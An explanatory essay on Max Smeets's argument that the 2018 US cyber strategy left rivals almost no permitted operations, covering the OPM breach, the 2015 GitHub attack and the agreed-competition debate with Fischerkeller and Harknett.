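# Max Smeets on red lines, signaling and thresholds in cyberspace

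## Red lines in cyberspace before and after the US strategy of 2018

In international politics, a red line is a limit that a state says or implies others may not cross without a response. Governments have long drawn red lines around borders and weapons, but drawing them in cyberspace is harder. One state can copy another's files, wipe its computers or cut off its electricity from the other side of the world, and most hostile operations do far less damage than a bomb, so there is no obvious point at which the targeted state should respond.

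Max Smeets studies cyber conflict as a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich and directs the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative, according to his biography on the US national security website Lawfare (*Max Smeets*). His book *No Shortcuts* (2022) is about why states struggle to build military cyber forces. In *There Are Too Many Red Lines in Cyberspace* (2019), a short Lawfare article, Smeets argued that the United States had gone from drawing too few red lines to drawing too many, and he dated the change to 2018.

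### Lines, signals and the law

A government makes a red line known through signals, which are statements or acts, such as presidential warnings or sanctions, meant to tell another state what it will or will not tolerate. Whether the line restrains anyone depends on its credibility, meaning how far others believe that the threatened response will follow. Rivals may not believe a clearly stated limit, and they may have no doubt that a government will retaliate against something even when it keeps its limits vague.

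One limit with a basis in law is the threshold of armed attack, the level of harm at which international law allows a state to use force in self-defence. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, Panetta (2012) described an operation well above this threshold, in which an attacker seizes control of critical switches and derails trains loaded with lethal chemicals. The speech also includes a case below it. Attackers had just disrupted the websites of large US banks by flooding them with traffic. This delayed customers but hurt nobody, and a missile strike in response would have been unlawful and unreasonable. The Shamoon virus falls between these two cases, and Panetta did not try to place it relative to the threshold. In August 2012, it overwrote the data on more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which had to replace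 them all.

Some writers use the term "red line" only for the legal threshold. Tennant, Nolan and House, in the journal *Æther*, define it as the point at which an act is so grievous that most states would accept the use of force in response as lawful. On that definition a state has only one red line in cyberspace, so it cannot have too many. Smeets uses the term more broadly, so that a state may also draw a red line at theft or election meddling, and may respond to a breach with sanctions or its own hacking.

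### What Washington had ruled out by 2018

Smeets names three limits that US officials had made plain before the change of strategy. The record bears out all three, with qualifications.

The gravest was a "cyber Pearl Harbor", Panetta's name for an attack that causes physical destruction and loss of life. He had in mind simultaneous strikes on critical infrastructure, combined with a physical attack on the country. He did not promise retaliation, but said the United States needed "the option to take action" on the president's order if it detected an imminent threat of this kind. General Keith Alexander, then head of both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, the military organisation for cyber operations, set a lower threshold. In February 2014 he told senators that an attack which "destroys government or other networks" would cross the line and could lead to war (Breaking Defense,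 2014). Such an attack need not kill anyone, and something like Shamoon, aimed at an American company, might have qualified. In 2016 the Pentagon gave the Senate another formula, reproduced in *What is an Act of War in Cyberspace?* (Aftergood, 2017). The president would judge each case on its facts, and officials should look closely at any operation that led to significant loss of life, injury, destruction of critical infrastructure or serious economic impact. Rivals could hardly doubt that mass destruction would bring a response, but they could not know which lesser attacks would.

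Another kind of limit concerned theft for profit. US officials accepted that governments spy on each other, but objected when a state stole designs from foreign companies and passed them to its own. On 16 September 2015 President Obama called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later he and President Xi announced an agreement. In the White House's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama says that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property "for commercial advantage". Xi made the same pledge, though in the interpreter's English he left out the words about commercial advantage. The American distinction depends on those words,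 which leave spying for reasons of state untouched. The two governments also agreed to meet twice a year to review how promptly each answered the other's requests for help with investigations. Neither president named a penalty for a breach, although Obama reserved "all of the tools at our disposal" to protect American companies. This limit is unusual because the rival publicly accepted it and took on the same obligation. By 2019, Smeets noted, security firms were reporting that China had resumed the theft, if it had ever stopped.

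The remaining limit was on tampering with polling or voter registration systems. Smeets writes that the Obama administration conveyed it to Russia before the 2016 election over the hotline between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages meant to prevent a nuclear crisis. The two governments had agreed in 2013 that the hotline could also carry messages about cyber incidents. CyberScoop reported that the White House confirmed contacting Moscow on 31 October 2016 about activity against state election systems. NBC Philadelphia published part of the message, as recounted by a senior official. It said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and added, "We will hold Russia to those standards," a pledge that did not specify what the United States would do.

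The administration warned Russia through several channels and did not consider the hotline the main one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, counted at least five direct warnings. The director of the CIA spoke to the head of Russia's security service on 4 August. Obama confronted President Putin at a summit in Hangzhou on 5 September, and on 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, handed the Russian ambassador a written message. US officials considered the warning delivered at Hangzhou. Rice saw the later use of the hotline as a way to answer Russia's frequent objection that Washington was not using the standard official channels. The warnings covered more than voting systems. Rice recalled that the aim at Hangzhou was to tell Putin that the United States knew what he was doing, that it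 had to stop, and that further steps would bring "serious consequences", which Obama deliberately left vague. The October message was more specific and threatened economic harm beyond anything Putin had yet seen.

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the activity against election systems "seemed to have curtailed". The Senate committee, which had more information, found that Russia kept releasing stolen emails, running covert social media operations and penetrating state voting infrastructure through Election Day. Rice believed that Russia could have done more but decided not to, and inferred that the warnings had some effect. The warnings may have deterred Russia from altering votes, but the evidence fits equally well with Russia never having intended to alter any.

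### Two complaints

According to Smeets, critics of this record complained that officials would not set red lines for fear of losing freedom in how to respond, and that when they did set a line, they failed to enforce it.

In a December 2015 report on deterrence, the Obama administration wrote that its public statements should stay "ambiguous on thresholds for response and consequences", according to Inside Cybersecurity. Its stated aim was to discourage rivals from operating just below the threshold, which differs slightly from the motive in Smeets's summary, freedom of manoeuvre. Kenneth Rapuano, an assistant secretary of defense in the Trump administration, repeated the point at a Senate hearing in October 2017. He said it was hard to define a threshold without inviting adversaries to "inch up close but short of it", as C4ISRNET (2017) reported. The two reasons for vagueness are separate,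 since a government that cared only about freedom of manoeuvre might still publish its limits and keep quiet about the punishment.

Others thought the vagueness was self-defeating. Jim Lewis, a specialist in cyber policy, told Inside Cybersecurity that ambiguity "probably hurts more than it helps", because opponents think it is a bluff or are confused by it. World Politics Review's *U.S. Failure to Clarify Interests in Cyberspace Weakens Deterrence* quotes Alexander, by then retired, who worried that the government might discover only after an attack that the act had been unacceptable, when "we didn't set the standard". In 2016 the Pentagon had no agreed definition of an act of war in cyberspace, but Lieutenant General Kevin McLaughlin of Cyber Command expected red lines to "firm up to some degree", as C4ISRNET (2016) reported. He added that much would depend on what the attacking country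 was trying to do. The agreement with China already worked that way, since the same intrusion was forbidden or tolerable depending on who profited from the stolen files.

Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, was the bluntest critic of US enforcement. He said in a September 2015 hearing, recounted in the historian Michael Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, that adversaries saw the US response as "timid and ineffectual". The following year seemed to prove him right. The administration threatened Putin in September but chose not to retaliate before the election, because officials feared looking partisan and feared that Russia would respond by attacking the voting systems themselves. Obama imposed sanctions, expelled Russian officials and closed Russian diplomatic facilities in December, some weeks after the election these measures were supposed to protect.

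McCain's charge, however, covered much more than broken promises. At the same hearing Admiral Michael Rogers, Alexander's successor, described Russian and Chinese intrusions that had gained a lasting presence in US networks. None of the three stated limits covered intrusion as such, so the US had no line against it to enforce, and to that extent the second complaint repeated the first.

### The change of 2018

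Both complaints assume that the remedy is to make better threats, by saying what is forbidden and then punishing it. In 2018, Cyber Command and the Pentagon gave up on that remedy for most hostile activity.

Rogers approved a document known as the Command Vision in March, shortly before he left. Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had been scholar-in-residence at the command and supported the vision, explained its reasoning in *United States Cyber Command's New Vision* (Harknett 2018). He argued that US officials had treated intrusions as either nuisance crime or possible surprise attacks on critical infrastructure, and had missed what lay between. Rivals were running campaigns of linked operations, each deliberately kept below the threshold of armed attack, which together wore down American diplomatic, economic and military power. States had once needed to seize territory, or threaten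 to, to shift the balance of power in this way. Years of steady theft from defence companies may cost a country its lead in a whole class of weapons, even though each stolen blueprint changes little and no single theft justifies the use of force. A threat to retaliate above a high threshold is useless against such a campaign, because the rival takes care never to reach it.

Cyber Command's answer was persistent engagement, which means contesting adversaries' cyber operations continuously instead of waiting for one bad enough to punish. Harknett describes three ways this creates friction. Stronger defences at home make it harder for an intruder to get in. Early interruption disrupts an operation before it reaches its target. Action against the adversary's own weak points forces it to move people and money from attack to defence. Unlike deterrence, the approach is supposed to work through this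 friction and not through the threat of later punishment. Credibility therefore matters less, because losing a server hinders a hacker whatever they believe about American resolve.

The Department of Defense (2018) took up the idea in its Cyber Strategy that September, under the name defend forward. US forces would "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", outside American networks, even when it fell below the level of armed conflict. In Warner's account, defend forward is the overall strategy and persistent engagement the way of operating within it. Rapuano later told Congress that the work ranged from gathering information on hostile hackers to exposing their tools in public and disrupting them directly, and that all of it required US operators to be inside the adversary's networks already. President Trump also replaced Obama's 2012 directive, which had called for "the least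 action necessary to mitigate threats", with a classified memorandum. Cyber Command soon used its new latitude against Russians who were planning to interfere in the 2018 midterm elections. Those elections passed without significant foreign interference, though Warner cautions that the effect of the operations is hard to judge without Russian records.

The older limits stayed in place. The Pentagon still undertook to deter cyber attacks that amounted to a use of force, backed by the full range of its military capabilities, and it endorsed the voluntary norms that a United Nations expert group had developed, including a prohibition on damaging civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime. The change concerned activity below the use-of-force threshold. General Paul Nakasone, who succeeded Rogers in May 2018, had given the reason for it at his confirmation hearing. In a remark that Smeets quotes,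 he said that the longer the United States stayed inactive, "the longer our adversaries are able to establish their own norms". If a state does something repeatedly without opposition, others come to treat it as accepted practice. The officials who defended ambiguity in 2015 had seen silence about thresholds as a way to keep rivals cautious, but Nakasone thought rivals would take inaction as a sign that they could carry on.

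One of the Pentagon's five objectives was to protect critical infrastructure from any hostile operation that might cause a "significant cyber incident", alone or as part of a campaign. The definition of such an incident includes demonstrable harm to US national security interests, foreign relations, the economy or public confidence. An operation that is harmless by itself can therefore fall under this objective if it is part of a more harmful campaign. In the published summary, the Pentagon did not name any kind of operation that rivals might conduct against the United States unopposed. Within six months, Smeets was arguing that the country had too many red lines.

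## Smeets's argument that almost nothing is left permitted

Smeets worked out what the 2018 strategy would mean for rivals if the United States applied it consistently, and then looked for a hostile operation that it would still allow. He did not base his claim on any new public warning to rivals.

Smeets started from a theory of how states might come to share limits without negotiating them. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019), Michael Fischerkeller, a defence researcher, and Harknett, who had supported the Command Vision, divided strategic rivalry in cyberspace into armed conflict and competition short of it. They expected rivals to learn from each other's conduct and restraint which operations each would accept. They called this process "tacit bargaining" and the bounded contest it produces "agreed competition". Persistent engagement was supposed to bring about agreed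 competition.

Cyber Command had reason to hope they were right, because it wanted both superiority over its rivals and a more stable cyberspace. In earlier work with Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, Smeets had warned that the United States could become more powerful in cyberspace without becoming more stable or secure. Agreed competition offered a way to have both superiority and stability, as long as the strategy left some activity that rivals could agree was permitted.

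### The steps of the argument

Smeets takes the strategy's central point to be that rivals should not conduct offensive cyber operations that, singly or together, weaken the position of the United States in the international system. Rational rivals, he argues, run operations for strategic advantage and not "to cause a nuisance or for fun". One way to gain an advantage is to weaken the United States, so the strategy rejects much of what they want to do. Smeets also rules out operations whose strategic purpose is uncertain today but which a rival could later link to others for a meaningful effect. That leaves only operations that help the rival, do not weaken the United States and could not contribute to weakening it later.

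The argument can take the form of a set difference, although this notation is a reconstruction and Smeets uses none. Let B be the operations against the United States that benefit a rival strategically. Let W be those that weaken the American position, alone or in combination, and let F be those that have not done so yet but could in future. The permitted competition is then

B − (W ∪ F)

which means every operation in B that belongs to neither W nor F. A pointless prank falls outside B. Washington might put up with it, but no rational rival would bother, so it does nothing to enlarge the space for competition.

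This formula does not by itself show that little is left permitted. If rivals could benefit only by weakening the United States, nothing would be left. Smeets claims only that this is one way for them to benefit, so how much is left depends on how many other ways there are. He does not survey them, but finds one example and treats the difficulty of finding more as evidence that there are few.

Smeets's argument relies heavily on set F, which is broad because he does not say how likely a future harm has to be. Suppose a rival breaks into an American government network and learns that the United States is not planning an attack. The rival benefits, and the United States may too if the discovery calms a nervous rival. But the rival could use the same access for theft or sabotage next year, which puts the operation in F. Most espionage would also fall in F, since a spy can rarely prove that stolen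 access or information will never serve another purpose.

### The personnel records

Smeets's main example of a change in attitude is the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. He puts the loss at almost 22 million records. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* gives a total of about 22.1 million people across two related incidents announced in 2015. The thieves took background investigation files on 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million who had never applied for a clearance and were mainly applicants' spouses or partners. They also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Smeets notes that the clearance forms recorded drug use, alcohol addiction and money troubles.

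Two senior intelligence figures reacted to the hack with professional respect. Smeets quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, as saying "don't blame the Chinese for the OPM hack". The words come from a summary of Hayden's view by Lawfare's editor, Wittes (2015), in *Michael Hayden*, but the summary is fair. In a column for The Washington Times (2015), Hayden wrote that he did not blame the Chinese and called the theft "legitimate state espionage". He did blame China for robbing American companies for commercial gain, and Obama and Xi's agreement would soon rest on the same distinction. Hayden wrote that an adversary could use the files to coerce, blackmail or recruit American sources, but he thought even a very harmful theft could be legitimate, depending on who stole from whom and for what purpose.

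Clapper's tribute was more guarded than Smeets's article makes it look. According to The Hill's *Intel chief*, he asked his audience not to take him the wrong way and then said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Smeets's quotation leaves out "kind of". Clapper added that the United States would not hesitate to do the same. At the same event, according to Garamone's *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue* (2015), he said such hacks would probably continue until those responsible faced some penalty, and that worry about unintended consequences was complicating a response.

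Smeets writes that no retaliation followed, but the Obama administration had decided that summer that it must retaliate, as the journalist David Sanger reported in *US decides to retaliate against China's hacking*. Officials thought the theft was too vast in scope and ambition for the usual practices for handling espionage, but they could not find a response that avoided an escalating cyber conflict. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *The United States' Feckless Cyber Deterrence Policy* (2015), drew on Sanger's story to criticise the administration for resolving to act without being able to decide what to do, or whether to do it in public. The contrast between tolerance before 2018 and prohibition afterwards is therefore less sharp than Smeets makes it. Some officials already thought in 2015 that China had gone too far, and they held back at least as much because they feared escalation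 as because they accepted the theft.

The breach clearly fails the new test. It gave Chinese intelligence a large advantage, and Smeets argues that the stolen data becomes more valuable when China combines it with data from other breaches, such as those at the health insurer Anthem, American Airlines and the hotel company Marriott. Together they could yield a database of whom current and former American officials meet, what they earn and where they go. Nobody died and no machine broke, so the theft stayed far below the threshold of armed attack, but its strategic effect could last for decades.

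Smeets concludes that such a breach would be "at the top of the list" of operations that Cyber Command would not tolerate. This is his inference, and he quotes no official saying so, but it is well supported. In *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations*, Nakasone (2019) counted the theft among the campaigns that had shown how cyber operations could cumulatively erode a country's power. He also wrote that the United States could not afford to let adversaries breach its "networks, systems, and data", and specified that data included personal information. At the White House's *Press Briefing on the National Cyber Strategy* (2018), John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, whose own records had been stolen, called the breach the kind of threat to privacy "that we're determined to deter".

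Neither Hayden nor Clapper said what the United States would do about another breach of this kind. Both said they would have taken the equivalent Chinese files given the chance. This is a further difficulty for setting norms through practice, because a government can hardly teach others by example to leave alone what it would take itself.

### The GitHub exception

The only operation Smeets can think of that passes his test is a Chinese attack on GitHub, an American website where programmers store and share code. It was a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic from many machines at once. The attackers targeted two pages that helped people in China get around the state's internet filter, one belonging to the anti-censorship group GreatFire.org and the other a Chinese mirror of the *New York Times*. Smeets reasons that the attack benefited China's regime by serving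 domestic censorship and did the United States no strategic harm in the short or long term.

He dates it to March 2018 and calls it the biggest such attack on record. These details do not belong together, and he appears to have merged two attacks almost three years apart.

The attack on the anti-censorship pages began on 26 March 2015. GitHub called it the largest in its history and believed that the attackers wanted it to remove "a specific class of content". Fortune (2015) reported that the attack lasted, for the most part, until 31 March and that GitHub had not named a culprit. Marczak, Weaver and colleagues (2015), in *China's Great Cannon*, a study for the Citizen Lab research group, found compelling evidence that the Chinese government was responsible. They traced the attack to a system on the same network links as the national filter, at two Chinese internet providers, and found signs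 that it shared code with the filter. The system intercepted foreign requests to servers of the Chinese search company Baidu. It let about 98 percent through and answered the rest with a malicious script that made the visitor's browser join the attack. Someone in Taiwan, for example, could unknowingly take part by opening a page with a Baidu advertisement.

The study also suggests why China might have used such a blunt method. GitHub encrypts its traffic, so the filter cannot block individual pages. China once blocked the whole site but lifted the block within two days, after local programmers objected.

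The other attack came on 28 February 2018. According to GitHub's *February 28th DDoS Incident Report* (2018), the site was down for five minutes and unreliable for another four. The attackers sent small forged requests to badly configured servers, which sent far larger replies to GitHub. This traffic peaked at 1.35 terabits per second. Akamai, which helped GitHub absorb it, called the attack the largest it had seen and possibly the largest ever disclosed, according to CircleID's *1.3 Tbps DDoS Attack Against GitHub is Largest Attack Seen to Date* (2018). GitHub did not identify an attacker or a motive in its report, and did not mention China or censorship.

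Smeets's reasoning still holds after the correction. He needs a case in which a rival gained and the United States lost nothing that mattered, and the 2015 attack fits. His argument never depended on the attack's size, and he concedes that some people might count a record-setting attack against it. The correct date matters in one respect, because the Command Vision also dates from March 2018. An unanswered Chinese attack in that month might have hinted at what the new approach would tolerate, but an attack in 2015 came too early to do so.

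Nakasone's article, which Smeets quotes elsewhere, is a bigger problem for Smeets's argument. It lists "China's disruption of GitHub (2015)" next to the theft from OPM, in a group of campaigns that also includes North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures and Iran's attacks on American banks. Nakasone, the general in charge of applying the new approach, thus grouped the one case Smeets treats as harmless with the one he treats as the clearest violation.

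There are reasons to side with Nakasone. Marczak and colleagues warned that a simple change of settings would let the same system deliver malware to chosen individuals whose computers contacted an unencrypted Chinese server. They also thought the attack might signal to other organisations the consequences of hosting such material, and they called the use of foreigners' devices a dangerous precedent. If GitHub had given in, a foreign government would have gained some control over what an American company publishes.

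However, the attack on GitHub seems to have done little immediate harm, and what China might do with the system later is not an effect of that attack. *An Analysis of China's "Great Cannon"*, a later version of the study by Marczak, Weaver and colleagues, examined the Amazon servers that the system had attacked earlier that month and found at most very modest disruption. Smeets's view that the United States suffered no strategic harm is defensible, but Nakasone, Cyber Command's commander, evidently did not share it. If Nakasone was right, Smeets's conclusion becomes stronger, because he has no example left of an operation that the strategy would permit.

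### Absolute and relative power

Whether the GitHub attack passes also depends on what it means to weaken a country's position. Suppose the United States has 60 units of power and a rival has 40, and the rival gains 10 from an operation that takes none from the United States. The United States is as strong as before in absolute terms, but its share of the total has fallen from 60 percent to about 55. If position means share, every rival gain weakens the United States, so W contains all of B and no competition is permitted. The GitHub attack would fail because, by Smeets's own account, China's regime benefited from it.

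American strategists lean towards this relative reading. Nakasone describes cyberspace as an environment in which rivals can challenge "relative power" without armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote in Lawfare in June 2019 that "adversaries are targeting relative power". Smeets's phrase about a country's position in the international system also suggests a comparison with other states. He can keep the GitHub exception only if stronger censorship at home does not improve China's position abroad. That is plausible for one attack on two web pages, but less so for censorship as a whole, which may help the government stay in power and leave it freer to act elsewhere.

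The absolute reading, by contrast, could permit many operations, unless the mere possibility of future misuse is enough to exclude them all. For example, a government that breaks into American email accounts to follow its own exiles gains something, but the United States loses no measurable power. Smeets describes the permitted space as tiny but not empty. That requires some rival gains to count against the United States and others not to, and he does not explain how to tell them apart.

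### Limits that nobody declared

No American official had announced this broad prohibition. The Department of Defense wrote that it must "assertively defend our interests in cyberspace below the level of armed conflict", which describes what American forces would do. Smeets turned that strategy into a rule about what rivals may not do. He can legitimately call this a red line, since red lines may be implied, but it is very different from the warning Obama gave Putin in person at Hangzhou.

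The United States had hardly more declared red lines in 2019 than in 2016. The "too many" in Smeets's title refers to how much a single general rule covers. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) accepted that American concern had broadened as he described, but disputed that it left so little permitted.

### The cost to norms

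Smeets argues that norms become harder to set as a result. Officials once struggled to tell rivals what they must not do, and now it is hard to see what rivals may do. His argument contains two difficulties, one of which is how much is prohibited. In tacit bargaining, each side holds back because it expects the other to leave it something, so a rival that may do nothing useful has little reason to hold back.

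The other is uncertainty. Everyone would understand a flat ban on entering American networks, even if nobody obeyed it. A ban on any operation that might eventually weaken the United States in combination with others is much harder to follow. A hacking unit that plans to steal from a hotel chain cannot know what American officials will conclude when they consider that theft alongside others from an insurer and an airline, and the officials may not know either until years later.

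Smeets objects to how much the strategy rules out, and his objection would stand even if Washington punished every violation. He says almost nothing about enforcement. He puts both of the critics' old complaints among the "problems of the past", but gives no example of the United States enforcing a limit under the new strategy. His article opens with reports of renewed Chinese commercial theft, undiminished Russian disinformation and a new wave of disruptive Iranian attacks, which if anything suggest a lack of enforcement. He also doesn't argue that a state with more red lines than it can defend makes all of them less believable, although a reader might expect that from the title.

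## Whether countering an operation declares it forbidden, and the risk of escalation

Smeets inferred which operations the United States forbids from those it had committed to counter. In April 2019 Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that this does not follow, because a state can counter an operation without considering it forbidden. Their reply builds on the theory of agreed competition, which Smeets had also started from.

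### Limits without a treaty

The theory adapts an idea of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who studied how limited wars grow. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described an "agreed battle", in which both sides have reasons not to widen a fight and therefore accept limits on it. They don't have to sign anything, understand the limits the same way or even follow the same rules. Each side learns what the other considers legitimate through their dealings over time. A state in an agreed battle seeks an advantage within the limits instead of threatening to go beyond them, as a state that relies on deterrence does.

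Fischerkeller and Harknett divided agreed competition into the range of the contest and the rules of conduct within it. They thought states had already tacitly agreed on the range, which runs from doing nothing up to, but not including, operations as harmful as an armed attack. They inferred this from years in which states had spied, stolen and meddled while staying below that limit. The rules were still forming, and states had yet to settle, for example, whether they could steal each other's personnel files.

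There was also a structural reason for the upper limit. On land, at sea and in the air, borders keep states apart between confrontations, and states prepare for the next one by building forces to threaten each other. Computer networks keep states in constant contact, so a state can reach a rival's sources of wealth and power without a war and has less reason to start one. This explains why states might prefer theft to war, but a state that was only afraid of American military strength would behave the same way. Fischerkeller and Harknett acknowledged in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* (2019) that American strength in armed conflict helps keep rivals below the limit.

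### Countering as a move in the contest

In their reply to Smeets, Fischerkeller and Harknett called the space for competition "wide and fluid". They thought states had tacitly ruled out very little apart from operations that resemble armed conflict. They argued that Smeets was wrong to treat American counter-campaigns as "declarations of unacceptability", because the purpose of those campaigns was to gain and keep the initiative.

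Cyber Command might disable a hacker's server without taking a view on whether the hacker broke a rule, just as a chess player blocks an attack without accusing the opponent of cheating. If so, Smeets's permitted space looks tiny only because he subtracted everything the United States resists instead of only what it considers forbidden.

Fischerkeller and Harknett give the example of North Korea, which steals currency to soften the effect of international sanctions. The United States tries to stop the thefts, North Korea keeps trying, and both stay within the limits of the contest. On the public evidence, both avoid tampering with the integrity of a currency itself, which could undermine the whole financial system. Fischerkeller and Harknett saw this as a limit the two states had reached without negotiating.

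The example distinguishes what a state resists from what it treats as out of bounds, and their reply depends on that distinction. But the example is weak evidence of tacit bargaining. North Korea wants the money it steals to keep its value, so it would have good reason to leave the currency intact even if no other state cared.

### What a rival could learn from it

The comparison with chess fails on one point, because chess players know the rules before they start, while states in agreed competition are supposed to discover them from each other's moves. Cyber Command wrote in its Vision that persistent action could "clarify the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable behavior in cyberspace". A rival whose server goes down can learn about the rules only if countering an operation conveys something about whether that operation is acceptable. If it does, Smeets was entitled to read countering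 as a signal about what is acceptable.

Fischerkeller and Harknett could avoid this dilemma if the United States countered unacceptable operations in a recognisably different way from how it counters those it merely dislikes. They suggested that states could signal their capabilities and some initial restraint, in the hope of restraint in return. They did not explain how a rival would tell the two kinds of response apart.

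Fischerkeller and Harknett's own February essay also gives Smeets some support. In it, they denied that the United States had accepted Chinese theft of intellectual property and personal data, Russian election interference, or North Korea's exploitation of SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange transfers. Their list includes the kind of theft that Smeets put first on his own list. It also includes North Korean bank theft, which they used two months later as their example of an operation that the United States may dislike even though it breaks no rules. The two statements are compatible only if such theft is not yet either accepted or forbidden.

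In June 2019 Fischerkeller and Harknett clarified that the word "agreed" was not normative and that states "do not have to like this game". States had agreed only in the sense that they had chosen to compete below the level of armed attack. On this reading, the space is wide because states do many things in it without starting a war. Smeets had asked how many of those things Washington would tolerate, and the answer could still be very few. His question matters more for setting norms, because a norm depends on what states accept from each other as well as on what they do.

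James Miller, a former undersecretary of defense for policy, and Neal Pollard, a former intelligence officer, thought the term "agreed competition" did harm. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), they supported a more active Cyber Command but wanted the United States to call commercial theft and election meddling "hostile acts". They argued that calling such operations agreed competition would imply that they were acceptable and make it harder to rally allies against them. Like Smeets, they had difficulty finding major operations against the United States that it would accept.

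Miller and Pollard did find, however, that states seemed to tolerate routine espionage, including breaking into a network to prepare for a possible later attack. If they described actual practice correctly, Smeets's argument excludes one of the few activities on which states already had a tacit understanding.

Herb Lin, who had written with Smeets about the Command Vision, imagined the Chinese military adopting a copy of it. Fischerkeller answered that a Chinese equivalent would not be shocking and need not be alarming. Lin (2021), in *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*, pointed out that the United States would then have no grounds for objecting to it, yet American agencies were already describing China's cyber activity as a major threat. Lin was also alarmed, because he did not want China to use persistent engagement to spread norms of censorship and state control. But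 he could not see why the theory would allow one country to promote its preferred norms this way but not another country.

When a government publicly condemns an operation, asks allies to condemn it and also disrupts it, its rival has strong reason to conclude that the government considers the operation unacceptable. Smeets's reading therefore fits American conduct as a whole better than it fits the disruption alone. Washington might still object to Chinese operations simply to gain an advantage, just as it might disable a server for that reason.

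Harknett and Fischerkeller later came closer to linking countering with prohibition. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), written with Emily Goldman of Cyber Command, they proposed that the United States declare which systems international law places off limits and use cyber operations to respond to violations. Perkovich reviewed the book in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022) and doubted that Russia, Iran or North Korea would change their behaviour to suit an American reading of the law. He thought tacit bargaining "too ambiguous to rely upon alone" and wanted senior leaders to tell their rivals which targets and effects they would not tolerate.

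### When one side is losing

Persistent engagement could also lead to escalation if it succeeds. Fischerkeller and Harknett acknowledged that Smeets's argument raises the question of what a state would do if it kept losing until its core power was at risk. They accepted that such a state might abandon the competition and turn to war or the threat of war, so the stronger side should hold back.

The strategy aims for a lasting advantage, so it is a large concession to say that a large enough advantage becomes dangerous. Miller and Pollard noticed that the concession also brings back deterrence, since the stronger state would be holding back for fear of what the weaker one might do. But they did not think a state should automatically hold back because it is ahead. In their view, the United States would be foolish to spy less on a potential adversary merely because the adversary was worse at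 spying.

Restraint also requires the stronger state to know when it is nearing a limit that its rival will fight to defend. Smeets wrote that it had become hard for others to work out American red lines. Cyber Command has the same difficulty judging how much disruption Moscow or Beijing will tolerate.

Cyber Command had said little in public about these dangers. *What Is Absent From the U.S. Cyber Command 'Vision'* (Lin and Smeets, 2018) notes that the words "escalate" and "escalation" do not appear in the command's Vision. Lin and Smeets accepted that policymakers might have worried too much about escalation in the past, but thought it unwise to ignore the risk entirely. They also wanted to keep some form of deterrence for unlikely attacks with grave consequences. At the command's first symposium, some participants had argued that persistence might make matters worse before it made them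 better. Lin and Smeets asked how the improvement would happen and how long it would take.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), who support the approach, also noticed that the Vision does not discuss the risk of escalation. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, they called this "a notable omission", since the Vision has a section on risks, which covers the strain on scarce cyber forces and the diplomatic harm of appearing to militarise cyberspace. They nevertheless concluded that fears of uncontrollable escalation were unwarranted.

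Part of this disagreement is over what "escalation" means. Fischerkeller and Harknett reserve the word for moves towards the effects of an armed attack, and call changes below that level "interaction". Miller and Pollard also count the growing boldness of hostile cyber operations, and non-cyber responses such as sanctions and indictments. The claim that cyber competition rarely escalates is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because under the narrower definition a contest could become far more damaging every year without escalating.

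### Other people's networks

Hackers seldom attack directly from their own country's computers, so Cyber Command may have to disrupt them on machines in a third country. In *Cyber Command’s Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, Smeets (2019) argued that commentators had overlooked how this would affect American alliances.

US military doctrine calls parts of cyberspace blue if the United States and its partners protect them, red if an adversary controls them, and gray otherwise. A server that Russian military intelligence controls is therefore red even if it is in the Netherlands, a US ally. The United States had long passed through such foreign networks or watched adversaries there. Under the new strategy, Smeets wrote, it wanted to disrupt adversaries in these networks all over the world.

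The only precedent Smeets knew of was an operation in which Cyber Command wiped Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. The United States notified the German government in some way but did not ask for its consent, which caused much frustration. Asking would often be impractical, since an adversary can move on during the talks. But Russia can choose where to host its operations, and Smeets expected it to prefer countries that are close to the United States but do not want American forces causing effects in their networks. Cyber Command would then have to leave the operation alone or offend an ally.

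Even if a counter-operation gives Russia no information about what is forbidden, it may cross a limit that Germany cares about. Fischerkeller and Harknett do not address this drawback in their reply.

### Evidence on escalation

In a chapter of Chesney, Shires and Smeets's *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, and Robert Jervis, a political scientist, asked when cyber operations calm or inflame a crisis. They found that no state had answered another state's cyber attack with military force. In quiet times, or when both sides want to contain a dispute, a cyber operation can relieve pressure. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled an airstrike for fear of casualties but let a cyber operation against Iranian computers go ahead.

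Healey and Jervis expected this calm to fail in some circumstances. Cyber operations might grow more serious until one starts a crisis. A crisis with other causes might tempt governments into attacks they would normally avoid. When war already looks likely, the belief that cyber attacks work best by surprise gives each side a reason to strike first. Most of the evidence for this calm comes from the decades after the Cold War, when the major powers had few crises severe enough to test it.

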